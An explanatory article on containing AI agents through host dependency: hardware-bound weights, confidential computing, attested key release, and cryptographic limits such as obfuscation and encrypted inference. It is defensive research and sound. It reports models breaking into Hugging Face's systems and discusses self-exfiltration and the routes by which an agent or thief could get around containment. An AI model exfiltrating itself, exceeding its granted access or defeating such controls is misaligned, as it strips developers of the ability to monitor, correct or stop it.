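# Host dependency as a way to contain AI agents outside approved infrastructure

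## What it means for an AI agent to depend on its host

Host dependency means that an AI system works only while its approved host supplies something it needs, such as a key, a chip or a service. The approved host is the machine or online service the developer permits the system to run on. If someone copies the system onto other machines, or the system copies itself there, the copy should fail without anyone having to notice it, track it down or send it a command. Makers of films, games and phones have long used the same idea against copying. In AI, it can also be used to contain the agent itself, which can act and may take part in its own copying.

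### Weights, inference and the agent loop

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) put the most advanced models at terabytes of storage and cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using the finished weights is cheap by comparison, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, which the thief might infer from the weights.

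Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. For a language model, inference only turns text into more text. To act, an agent needs a second program, the agent loop (also called a "harness" or "scaffold"). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The loop combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The loop carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer.

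The Codex loop runs on the user's own computer, while the model runs on a remote server that receives each prompt over the network. Part of the reason is that large models need specialized chips, which are kept in data centers. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI systems against states, noted that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops as well, a practice she expected to shrink (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). The loop is a light, ordinary program that is most useful close to the files it edits.

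Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives further reasons for separation. The company at first ran the loop, the session log and the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's code runs) in a single container on one server. If the container failed, the session was lost. This setup also put code written by the model next to credentials, the secret tokens that give access to accounts. An attacker who planted an instruction in text the model read only had to get the model to look through its own environment to find them. Anthropic therefore separated the loop, log and sandbox. If a loop crashes now, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

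An agent's loop is the easy part to move because it is small and replaceable, and most of the state it must keep is a log. The model's weights are large, costly and usable only on powerful machines, so they are the natural place to attach a lock for containment.

### Three situations that the word "escape" runs together

An agent can act outside approved infrastructure while its model stays inside. The loop, or code that the loop has started, reaches machines it isn't authorized to use, but each further decision still requires a call to the developer's servers. This possibility caused concern in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was using in internal cybersecurity work broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the forum discussion *But have the weights left the server*, after the incident, one participant pointed out that the harness could leave while the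 weights stayed where they were. A copied loop with valid credentials for inference would be enough to keep the agent going. The developer can stop such an agent by refusing its calls, but first has to tell them apart from the calls of ordinary customers.

Exfiltration is the copying of weights or another part of an AI system out of approved infrastructure. Copied weights are a more serious problem because whoever runs them has the whole model and doesn't need to call the developer again. The developer can then no longer monitor the model's use or refuse requests. As Thiergart observed, the new holder can also remove the safety training.

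An agent may also continue on a replacement model, meaning a different model, openly released or trained on the original's outputs, that the loop calls instead. Bolin mentions that users can point the Codex loop at any server that offers the same interface. The agent would keep its instructions, its log and any credentials or money, but it would have the new model's abilities. A Codex agent might lose part of its history, because Codex stores some of the model's earlier reasoning, and its condensed summaries of long conversations, in encrypted form for OpenAI's servers to decrypt. Bolin describes this as ordinary engineering, not containment, and the loss to a runaway agent would probably be modest, but it is an existing example of an agent's memory depending on its original host.

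### Leike's argument about self-exfiltration

Jan Leike, who then co-led alignment research at OpenAI, explained why copied weights matter in a 2023 blog post, which *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes at length. His rule of thumb for the near future was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Legal ownership helps little once the model runs on someone else's servers. The developer can contact the administrators, but they may be slow, unhelpful or impossible to find. Copying is also very hard to undo, because backups are easy to make and nobody can be sure of having found them all.

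Leike thought this could happen if a misaligned model copied itself out against its developer's intent, or if a person inside or outside the company instructed it to. Whether a model capable of leaving would do so depends on its alignment, which is hard to verify.

Leike thought an escaped model would probably fall behind the state of the art because it would lack chips and research skill, and that it would lose relative influence as newer models appeared. He thought it might settle into a niche, perhaps a criminal one, that paid for its computing. He also noted that tighter security makes escape rarer, but that the models that do escape will be more capable and do more damage.

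Leike treats copying as the point of no return because a copy works wherever there are enough chips. Host dependency is an attempt to change that by making the model need something that a copy outside its approved host lacks. The developer could then lose track of every backup and still not face a running model. The selection effect remains, however, because a model or thief capable of getting terabytes past strong defenses is also more likely to be able to defeat the dependency.

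### How dependency differs from sandboxing and shutdown

Sandboxing tries to keep an agent from leaving approved infrastructure by restricting what its code can reach. Once the agent gets around the restriction, the sandbox has no further effect, and host dependency begins to matter. Developers can use both. After the July incident, OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access, together with further controls on access to weights.

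A shutdown command can also work after an agent leaves approved infrastructure, but only if the agent obeys it or someone willing to enforce it controls the machine. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on July 23, 2026, relies on control of the machine. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. A developer can comply on the servers it runs, but for a copy on a stranger's machines it would be left writing to administrators, as Leike described. With host dependency, the copy instead stays off unless the approved host keeps supplying what it needs.

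Any large model also depends on computing power in general, but this is a weaker dependency. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which affects whether legal requests to take them down will work. The need for computing power limits where a stolen model can run, but any sufficiently large data center would do, including one whose owner ignores the requests. In the strict sense, "host dependency" applies only when the developer has chosen which host the model can run on.

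### Four means of creating the dependency

The host must supply something that cannot simply be copied along with the rest of the agent. Developers and researchers have proposed four ways to do this.

The first binds the weights to hardware. A hardware lock changes a model so that it fails on other chips (a hard lock) or runs worse or slower on them (a soft lock). Some designs use a physically unclonable function (PUF), the accidental differences that manufacturing leaves in every chip, which serve as a fingerprint that is hard to copy. The lock's security depends on how hard it is to learn the fingerprint, or to repair the model so that it no longer needs one.

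Confidential computing protects a model's weights while they are in use. A thief who steals encrypted weights can't read them without the encryption key, a secret number used to decrypt them. But a computer must decrypt the weights to run them, and ordinary encryption doesn't protect them at that point. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) whose identity someone has checked. A TEE is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner.

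Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip that lets a distant party check what hardware and software a machine is running. Attestation alone does not make an agent depend on its host. The dependency arises when a key server releases the key that decrypts the agent's weights only after receiving a satisfactory attestation, an arrangement known as attested key release.

In service dependence, the developer keeps inference, or another function the agent needs to operate, on its own servers and supplies it call by call. This requires no special chip, and most commercial agents already work this way. The dependence fails if someone obtains the function elsewhere, for instance by copying the model's weights.

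In 2024, RAND included confidential computing among the measures for its second-highest security level. The experts it interviewed disagreed on many points but overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the strategic next step for protecting model weights. RAND also described the technology as nascent and, as of mid-2024, not ready for production.

### Who might try to run a copy

How well any of these means works depends on the attacker. The same RAND report sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, by people, time, money and starting position. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the classes unchanged.

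| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access |
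| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from varied professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND matched each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection likely to thwart that class, except SL5, which is protection that one could plausibly claim would thwart it. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps beginning on SL4 and some well below.

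The scale rates groups of people, and an AI model fits it badly. A model acting alone most resembles the insider in OC3 because it already runs on machines that trust it to some degree, and Thiergart urged developers to treat AI systems as a new type of insider threat. Its skill may belong to a higher class. OpenAI wrote after the July incident that its models could, without sufficient safeguards, find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. A model can attack software, misuse credentials and rent a server if it has money, but it has no way to touch hardware, so it cannot open the server's case or examine a chip under a microscope. A lock that can be broken only by physical tampering may therefore be good enough against it. Thiergart thinks no containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, though strong containment could delay its escape.

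A human helper removes much of that limitation. The helper might be a sympathizer, a paid stranger who does not know the employer is an AI, or an employee of the developer, as in Leike's case of a person who instructs the model to leave. Helpers can sign contracts, buy chips and keep a computer at home, and those who work in a guarded building can connect a device to a machine there. Few could do laboratory work on a processor, and the model's advice would only partly make up for their lack of equipment and practice.

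Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need the model's cooperation, because the weights are just a file. The thief's main advantage comes after the theft, when the copy runs on a machine the thief owns, with no guards and no time pressure. A trusted execution environment (TEE) on that machine has to keep its secrets from someone with physical access to the hardware, who can also buy more chips of the same type and ruin as many as the budget allows. If a key extracted from one chip is then accepted everywhere as proof of a genuine chip, the result is a class break, in which a single success defeats the protection on every chip of the same kind.

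States can do all this with more people and more patience, and they have options other attackers lack, such as intercepting equipment on its way to a data center or putting legal pressure on its manufacturer. RAND warned that cost estimates for a single attack are misleading when the attacker is a state, because a state spreads the expense of its tools over many operations. It also listed armed break-in and military takeover among its 38 ways to get at weights. Those two show a limit of host dependency, since an attacker who seizes the approved host has everything the model depends on and no reason to move the weights.

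No class of attacker needs to defeat a lock to use a replacement model. RAND counts distillation (training a new model on an existing one's outputs) among the threats to weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the techniques for building models can leak in a conversation. Locks on the original weights don't prevent either. Each cell in the table below gives what the means of containment would have to withhold for the agent to stop working.

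| Situation | Weights bound to hardware | Confidential computing | Remote attestation | Service dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts outside, the model stays inside | Nothing useful: the weights are on their approved chips | Nothing useful: the weights are in their approved TEE | Inference, from any loop whose machine cannot prove its identity | Inference, once the developer recognizes the agent's calls |
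| The weights run elsewhere | The approved chip's fingerprint, or correct results without it | Readable weights, from everyone outside the TEE | The decryption key, from any machine that fails the check | A function that the copied weights do not contain |
| The agent continues on a replacement model | Nothing: the new model has no lock | Only logs or credentials that the developer kept inside a TEE | Only outside services whose owners demand a check | Only tools or records that exist solely on the developer's servers |

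## What cryptographic theory allows and rules out

Host dependency has to hold against someone who owns the machine the copy runs on. Software alone, however cleverly written, seems unable to stop the owner from taking the model and running it elsewhere. Running a model means computing with its weights, and whoever fully controls a machine can observe its computations and copy what they observe.

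### Testing the observation argument

A language model produces text by multiplying its weights with numbers derived from the prompt, but this computation need not happen on the user's machine. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can provide the tool without the file by keeping the weights on its own servers and answering requests over a network. This is service dependence, and the observation argument doesn't apply to it, because the user controls none of the machines that hold the weights. Shevlane considered it much stronger than trying to control copies on users' hardware, which the chapter calls an "uphill struggle".

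The owner of an ordinary computer can observe everything that happens on it. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in a chip's memory, anyone with access to the hardware can potentially extract them, even if the software serving the model is trustworthy. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the practical way to prevent this, but there is also a mathematical way, which is to scramble the numbers passing through the processor so well that an owner might record all of them and learn nothing useful.

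Scrambling doesn't prevent copying, however. Ordinary software is a string of bits, and the same bits with the same inputs give the same outputs on any machine, so an owner can copy a program without understanding it. If the program tests its host to find out where it is running, an owner who knows the approved host's responses can supply them. Scrambling can at most protect something inside the program, such as a check for permission, and the permission has to come from an outside source that the owner can't copy.

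### Obfuscation

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) studies models that users run on their own machines but that give good answers only with the owner's permission for each input. The simplest design checks for a valid digital signature before running the model. Anyone who can read the program can delete the check and keep the model, so the designer has to combine the two in a way that nobody can separate. In cryptography, obfuscation means making a program unintelligible while keeping it working.

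The most ambitious definition of obfuscation, the "virtual black box", requires that an obfuscated program reveal nothing beyond what a person could learn by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010) that no method can achieve this for all programs. They first announced the result in 2001.

Their proof starts with two small programs built around two long random secrets, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is exactly α, and only zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can query the two programs but can't see their code will almost certainly get only zeros, because the chance of guessing α shrinks exponentially with its length, so they can't tell C from a program that always outputs zeros. But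 someone who has the code of C, however scrambled, can feed it to D, which will output 1. Given the all-zeros program instead, D would almost certainly output 0. Having the scrambled code therefore lets someone learn something they couldn't learn from queries alone. Barak and colleagues then joined C and D into a single program with a switch, to extend the result to the obfuscation of one program.

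A better scrambling method wouldn't help, because any working code for C is enough. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography relies), the result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time and needs to hide only one bit. It also holds if the obfuscated program only approximately matches the original. Under assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, it extends to shallow circuits of units that add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. These circuits are close relatives of neural networks, so the simplicity of a neural network's operations doesn't avoid the result.

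The theorem does not rule out a method that works for some useful class of programs or meets a weaker definition of obfuscation. The paper describes its counterexamples as "somewhat contrived", and the proof does not show that a language model is one of them.

Barak and colleagues also proposed such a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart with feasible effort. In effect, the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of that size with the same behavior. This may be less protection than a developer wants, because if every such program that behaves like the model exposes usable weights, the obfuscated one may expose them too.

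For years nobody knew how to achieve even indistinguishability obfuscation on assumptions that cryptographers trusted. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that it is possible for all circuits of polynomial size, provided that four mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. One of the four, which concerns groups used in elliptic-curve cryptography, would be easy for a large quantum computer. Cheng and colleagues state a theorem that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for a class of AI models, and nobody can forge permissions, then a permission scheme can resist attempts to extract the model. An agent protected in this way would need a fresh permission from its developer for every new input.

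The proof by Jain and colleagues shows what is possible in principle, but polynomial growth in size and running time can still make a program with billions of weights too large or slow for any computer to run. The obfuscation tools available today add almost no overhead, but Cheng and colleagues point out that they have no provable guarantee and that a dedicated reverse engineer can defeat them.

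### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and whoever holds the key can decrypt it to get at least approximately what the same calculation would have given on the original numbers. The machine's owner can watch the whole computation but sees only encrypted numbers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions research on this kind of cryptographic computing as an alternative to TEEs for protecting weights in use.

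A thief could still copy the encrypted weights and run them anywhere, but the output would be unreadable, and an agent loop can't carry out an action it can't read. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the model's owner keeps the key and decrypts an output only if the input was authorized, so the agent would depend on the key holder for everything it did. The key holder would need to guard against being sent a piece of the encrypted weights to decrypt in place of an output, because FHE doesn't by itself prove that the machine performed the right computation, as *Cerium* (2025) notes.

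Most research on FHE for language models addresses the reverse problem, hiding a user's prompt from the company running the model. In that arrangement the weights sit unencrypted on the server, and Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that they do not protect the weights. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists encrypted weights and encrypted prompts as the two usual arrangements and treats the choice between them as a matter of speed.

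Encrypting the weights could make computation much slower. Much of the work with unencrypted weights is multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one, whereas encrypting the weights means both numbers are encrypted. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes that kind of multiplication as requiring substantially more computation. The published figures are therefore best read as a minimum for the computation containment would need with similar methods.

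Most of the newest figures are for Llama-3-8B, an openly released model with eight billion weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and Fan and colleagues report how long it takes to read a 128-token prompt. *ROSETTA* (2026) and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) give times for producing each further token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, a far smaller model from 2019, but also keeps the choice of each token encrypted. The A100 and H100 in the table are Nvidia data center chips.

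| Task, with encrypted prompts and unencrypted weights | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 seconds | Fan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds | You and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B produces one token | One GPU | Under 100 seconds | Yu and colleagues |
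| Llama-3-8B produces one token, using a rebuilt version of Cachemir | One A100 | 8.2 to 9.8 minutes | *ROSETTA* |
| Llama-3-8B produces one token | One A100 | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes | *ROSETTA* |
| GPT-2 small produces one token and feeds it back | One H100 | 544 seconds | Kanpak and Unat |

The two times for Cachemir differ by a factor of at least five. A competing team produced the slower one by rebuilding the method in its own software and estimating the total from the measured times of the parts. Differences in implementation and hardware may therefore explain some of the gap.

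Even at the favorable speeds, encrypted inference is far too slow for an agent. An agent that writes 500 tokens before each action would need about 43 hours per action at 5.2 minutes per token, or about 14 hours at 100 seconds per token. Without encryption, a model of this size produces tens of tokens per second on the same kind of chip, so 5.2 minutes per token is roughly 10,000 times slower. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues put the typical overhead of FHE at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

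The work by Kanpak and Unat also suggests how a copy could contact its developer less often. In earlier systems, the key holder had to decrypt the model's output at every step, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. Their system chooses each token under encryption, so the key holder can stay offline until the text is complete. If the same approach worked with encrypted weights, an agent would need the developer once per action instead of once per token. However, they project that bootstrapping, which refreshes encrypted numbers so that the computation can continue, would by itself take 0.44 hours per token for Llama-3-8B with only 32 tokens of context.

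These running times are falling quickly. Fan and colleagues measured 1,652 seconds for the 128-token prompt with an older method called THOR, and 366 seconds with their own. Two months later, You and colleagues reported 94.5 seconds on the same type of chip. A further hundredfold speedup would make FHE usable with small models for tasks that don't need fast responses, but the models that developers most want to contain are much larger than Llama-3-8B.

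### One-time programs

In 2008 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed one-time programs, which a user can run only once, on an input of their choice. Software alone can't enforce this limit, because the user could copy the program before running it, so their design adds simple hardware tokens. Each token stores two secret keys, releases the one the user asks for and destroys the other.

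The program is a garbled circuit, an encrypted form of a computation in which each input bit has one key for 0 and another for 1. A user who gets exactly one key per bit can compute the output for the input those keys encode, but learns nothing about the output for any other input.

An agent built this way would need a supply of unused tokens. A thief who copied only its files couldn't run it, and if the developer sent no more tokens, the agent would stop running once its stock ran out. But tokens work anywhere, so a thief who took the stock along with the files could use it up on other machines. The scheme limits how many times the agent runs, but it limits where the agent runs only insofar as the developer controls the tokens. It also requires trusting the token hardware, though this is much simpler than a processor. Anyone who could read both keys in the tokens could run the program on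 further inputs.

Running a language model as a one-time program is impractical. A garbled circuit works only once, so the developer would have to prepare and deliver a new one for every run. Llama-3-8B performs billions of multiplications per token, and each multiplication requires many logic gates, each with its own encrypted data. The circuit for a single token would be far larger than the model. One-time programs suit small computations, such as producing a limited number of digital signatures.

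### Quantum copy protection

No procedure can duplicate an unknown quantum state, and measuring one generally disturbs it. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed using this to protect software from copying. The program would be a quantum state that lets its holder compute a function on any input but not produce two states that both compute it.

This protection can't work for a function that users can learn from its outputs, because they could write their own program for it. Aaronson showed that all other functions could be protected in an idealized setting where everyone can consult a special quantum oracle (an imaginary device that answers certain questions instantly). Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa later proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that without such an oracle some functions can't be protected even though nobody can learn them from their outputs. Like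 the result on black-box obfuscation, this rules out a universal method but leaves open whether particular functions can be protected.

A quantum-protected agent would depend on a physical object and on a quantum computer able to run it. It couldn't leave over an ordinary internet connection, which carries only bits, but someone could carry its quantum state away or send it over a quantum link and run the original elsewhere. This copy protection prevents an escaped agent from multiplying but doesn't tie it to its approved host. It also requires an error-corrected quantum computer that can preserve a program with billions of weights through repeated use, which is far beyond any existing machine.

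### What a proof can settle

Some limits apply however skilled the defender is. One of them concerns the answers that a protected model gives to authorized users, since every answer reveals something about the model. Cheng and colleagues consider an attacker who collects N randomly chosen authorized answers and fits a new model from the same family to them. The new model's average squared error will be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

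N ≥ C (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here C is a constant and d measures how varied the functions in that family are. To prevent such copying, the developer has to keep the number of answers below a limit of the same form. The result applies equally to obfuscated models, encrypted models and models behind an online service. But a developer can't use it to judge when copying becomes a concern, because d is enormous for a language model and the formula leaves out the computing power needed to find the best fit.

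Other proofs assume that the attacker has only a feasible amount of computing power. If the underlying mathematical problem is hard and the engineers implement the scheme correctly, no such attacker can break it within the conditions of the proof, even an AI system more capable than the scheme's designers. This makes such proofs attractive for containing agents whose skills are hard to predict. But nobody has proven that these problems are hard, and a person or an AI that found a fast algorithm for one of them would break every scheme that relies on it. The conditions of a proof can also exclude some attacks. Fan and colleagues, for example, assume that the server follows the protocol and exclude side channels, such as leaks through timing, and none of these proofs covers a stolen key.

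Theory is least helpful for estimating the resources an attacker would need. An impossibility theorem applies equally to a check that one person can remove in an afternoon and one that would occupy a skilled team for a year. RAND's classes of attackers differ in team size, skill and time, and obfuscation without a security proof might still stop an amateur. Researchers have to build these systems and try to break them to find out how much time, money and access an attack would take.

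## Design documents for releasing model keys only to approved machines

Attested key release is faster than computing on encrypted weights because it decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which must first prove its identity. The developer must therefore trust the chip's manufacturer as well as the mathematics of encryption. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a reference design for serving AI models this way.

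### From encrypted file to running model

The developer first encrypts the finished weights. The file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because nobody can use it without the key. The key stays in a key management service, a guarded system that performs a few operations with its keys and restricts who may request those operations. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) proposes shipping the encrypted weights as a container image, the usual package for cloud software. It describes exploratory work, not a supported product.

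Next, the machine that will run the model starts up and measures its firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware), its operating system and the program that will load the model. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The loader contains no secrets, since anyone with a copy could take it apart and find them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend opening its source code to inspection, so that the developer, the cloud company and possibly the customers can confirm that it doesn't leak weights or prompts.

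The chip then signs the measurements. Its signing key is derived from a secret set at manufacture, and a chain of certificates links the key to the manufacturer. The signed statement also contains a public key that the TEE created for this one exchange. Anyone can encrypt a message with that public key, but only the TEE can decrypt it.

A verifier at the key service now decides whether to release the key. In the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, the verifier starts by sending a random, single-use challenge. The signed statement has to include this challenge, so a machine can't reuse an old one. According to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the verifier checks the certificates, the signature, the statement's freshness and whether the chip's credentials have been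 revoked. It also compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.

If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it. The machine's owner can see the message but can't read it. An owner who forwards another machine's statement can't read the reply either, because only the TEE that made the statement can decrypt it. The TEE then uses the key to decrypt the weights in its protected memory, and the model can start.

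### Attesting a processor and a GPU together

Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. If the verifier checked only the main processor, an approved processor could pass decrypted weights to a GPU whose memory the machine's owner can read.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs protect model weights. For attestation, the verifier receives one signed statement about the virtual machine on the Intel processor and another about the NVIDIA GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the processor only after attestation succeeds. The processor's trusted execution environment then decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in a part of its memory that hardware firewalls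 isolate from the rest of the machine. If several GPUs share a model, the hardware also encrypts the links between them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider a simpler arrangement in which only the GPU can obtain the key. The processor forwards encrypted data that it can't read, so it doesn't need a TEE. For chips without confidential features, a designer can attach the chip exclusively to the processor's TEE, but the data then crosses the connection between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this second approach "not airtight".

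The newest hardware extends the check to more parts. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale*, from November 2026, previews a system built on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin machines. Microsoft plans to demonstrate it on a single node, whereas a full rack holds 72 GPUs. In the demonstration, the system will collect a signed token for the platform's firmware, another for the core of the customer's operating system, and measurements from each of four GPUs. A verifier will confirm that the two tokens belong together and compare the GPU measurements with values NVIDIA has published as good. The system will then load a 397-billion-parameter model and answer a request. Because the verifier runs locally, the demonstration won't test whether a distant key service refuses an unapproved machine, which is the step containment depends on.

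### What a thief can do with the encrypted file

Suppose someone copies the encrypted weights out of cloud storage, which nothing in the file prevents. On an ordinary server, the loader requests the key but has no TEE to sign a statement, so the key service refuses. On a server with a real TEE and an altered loader, the signature is valid but the measurement isn't on the approved list, so the key service refuses again. In both cases the verifier's check fails before any weights are decrypted, so the copied file is useless.

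That result depends on what the policy lists. Attestation shows what kind of chip and software a machine has, but not, by itself, who owns the machine or where it is. A policy that lists only chip types and programs would therefore let the model run on an outsider's machine of the same kind, although the outsider still couldn't read its weights. Strict host dependency also requires the policy to identify individual machines, or the key service to accept requests only from places the developer controls.

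Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores the encrypted model until they can break into the key service or until a quantum computer or a mathematical advance defeats the encryption. A developer who discovers the theft can encrypt the model under a new key and destroy the old one, so that breaking into the key service no longer unlocks the stolen copy. The risk that someone defeats the encryption remains for as long as the model is worth running.

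Unencrypted copies of the weights may be an easier target. The reference design protects a model only while it is answering requests. Training normally happens outside a TEE and leaves unencrypted weights behind, as do careless backups. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copies immediately after encryption or training the model inside a TEE, so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights.

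### How far the designs have come

In 2024, RAND judged confidential computing for AI not ready for production, but companies now sell it. NVIDIA's product page *What Is Confidential Computing?* advertises attestation on its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and lists protecting model weights in other companies' buildings among the main uses. InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) reports that Microsoft has made confidential virtual machines generally available on Azure Local, its platform for customers' own premises. Such a general-purpose product can hold a model, but its availability isn't evidence that anyone uses it to guard weights.

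Under the Weight Custody Manifest, an AI developer attaches to its model a signed file that identifies the weights and states the conditions for decrypting them. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, told Pogorelec that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas the manifest "protects the model from the customer".

The public demonstration tests only the logic for deciding whether to release a key. It runs the key service and the model's loader as a single ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the program released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also passes, but it uses artificial certificates and doesn't check any GPU signatures. OPAQUE says it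 separately ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Even with real chips, a valid signature doesn't prove that a genuine chip produced it, because an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key can also produce valid signatures. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such hardware.

It is harder to establish which developers run their most capable models this way. Cohere, a Canadian developer, says it does so for Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation of its models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the aim is to keep customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud company. Cohere also plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak that data. The same hardware could protect Cohere's weights, but a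 promise about customers' data is little evidence of who can obtain the key to the model. Anthropic helped write the reference design, but the design doesn't describe how Anthropic serves Claude.

### What confidential mode costs

Most of the measured slowdown comes from communication, not computing. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. On one GPU, each command from the processor took about 12 microseconds longer with confidential mode on, because it had to pass through an encrypted channel. Standard software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds up to about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that took 4.51 milliseconds with confidential mode off. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay.

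The table compares output, in tokens per second, with that of the same hardware in normal mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a part of Mozilla, report larger drops, of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the output in confidential mode. The model-swapping test comes from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which found 45–70% more output without confidential mode.

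| Task | Hardware | Loss of output in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a model with 229 billion parameters, tuned software | Four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving the same model, tuned software | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving a model with 8 billion parameters, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
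| Serving Mistral-7B | One H100 | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Repeatedly swapping models in and out of memory | One H100 | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid, who report the low figures, work at a company called Confidential.ai and so probably have an interest in them. They also publish the unfavorable results, and their explanation for the difference is specific enough for others to test. Software moved into a TEE unchanged can lose more than a third of its output, even if NVIDIA is right to advertise that customers can move any workload into one within minutes and without changing code.

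Users also wait longer for an answer to begin. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the wait grew by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for the Qwen model. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity on similar machines. However, they turned off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, and a cautious developer might not accept that configuration. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on a newer H200 GPU, the penalty shrank as the server handled more requests at once and longer prompts.

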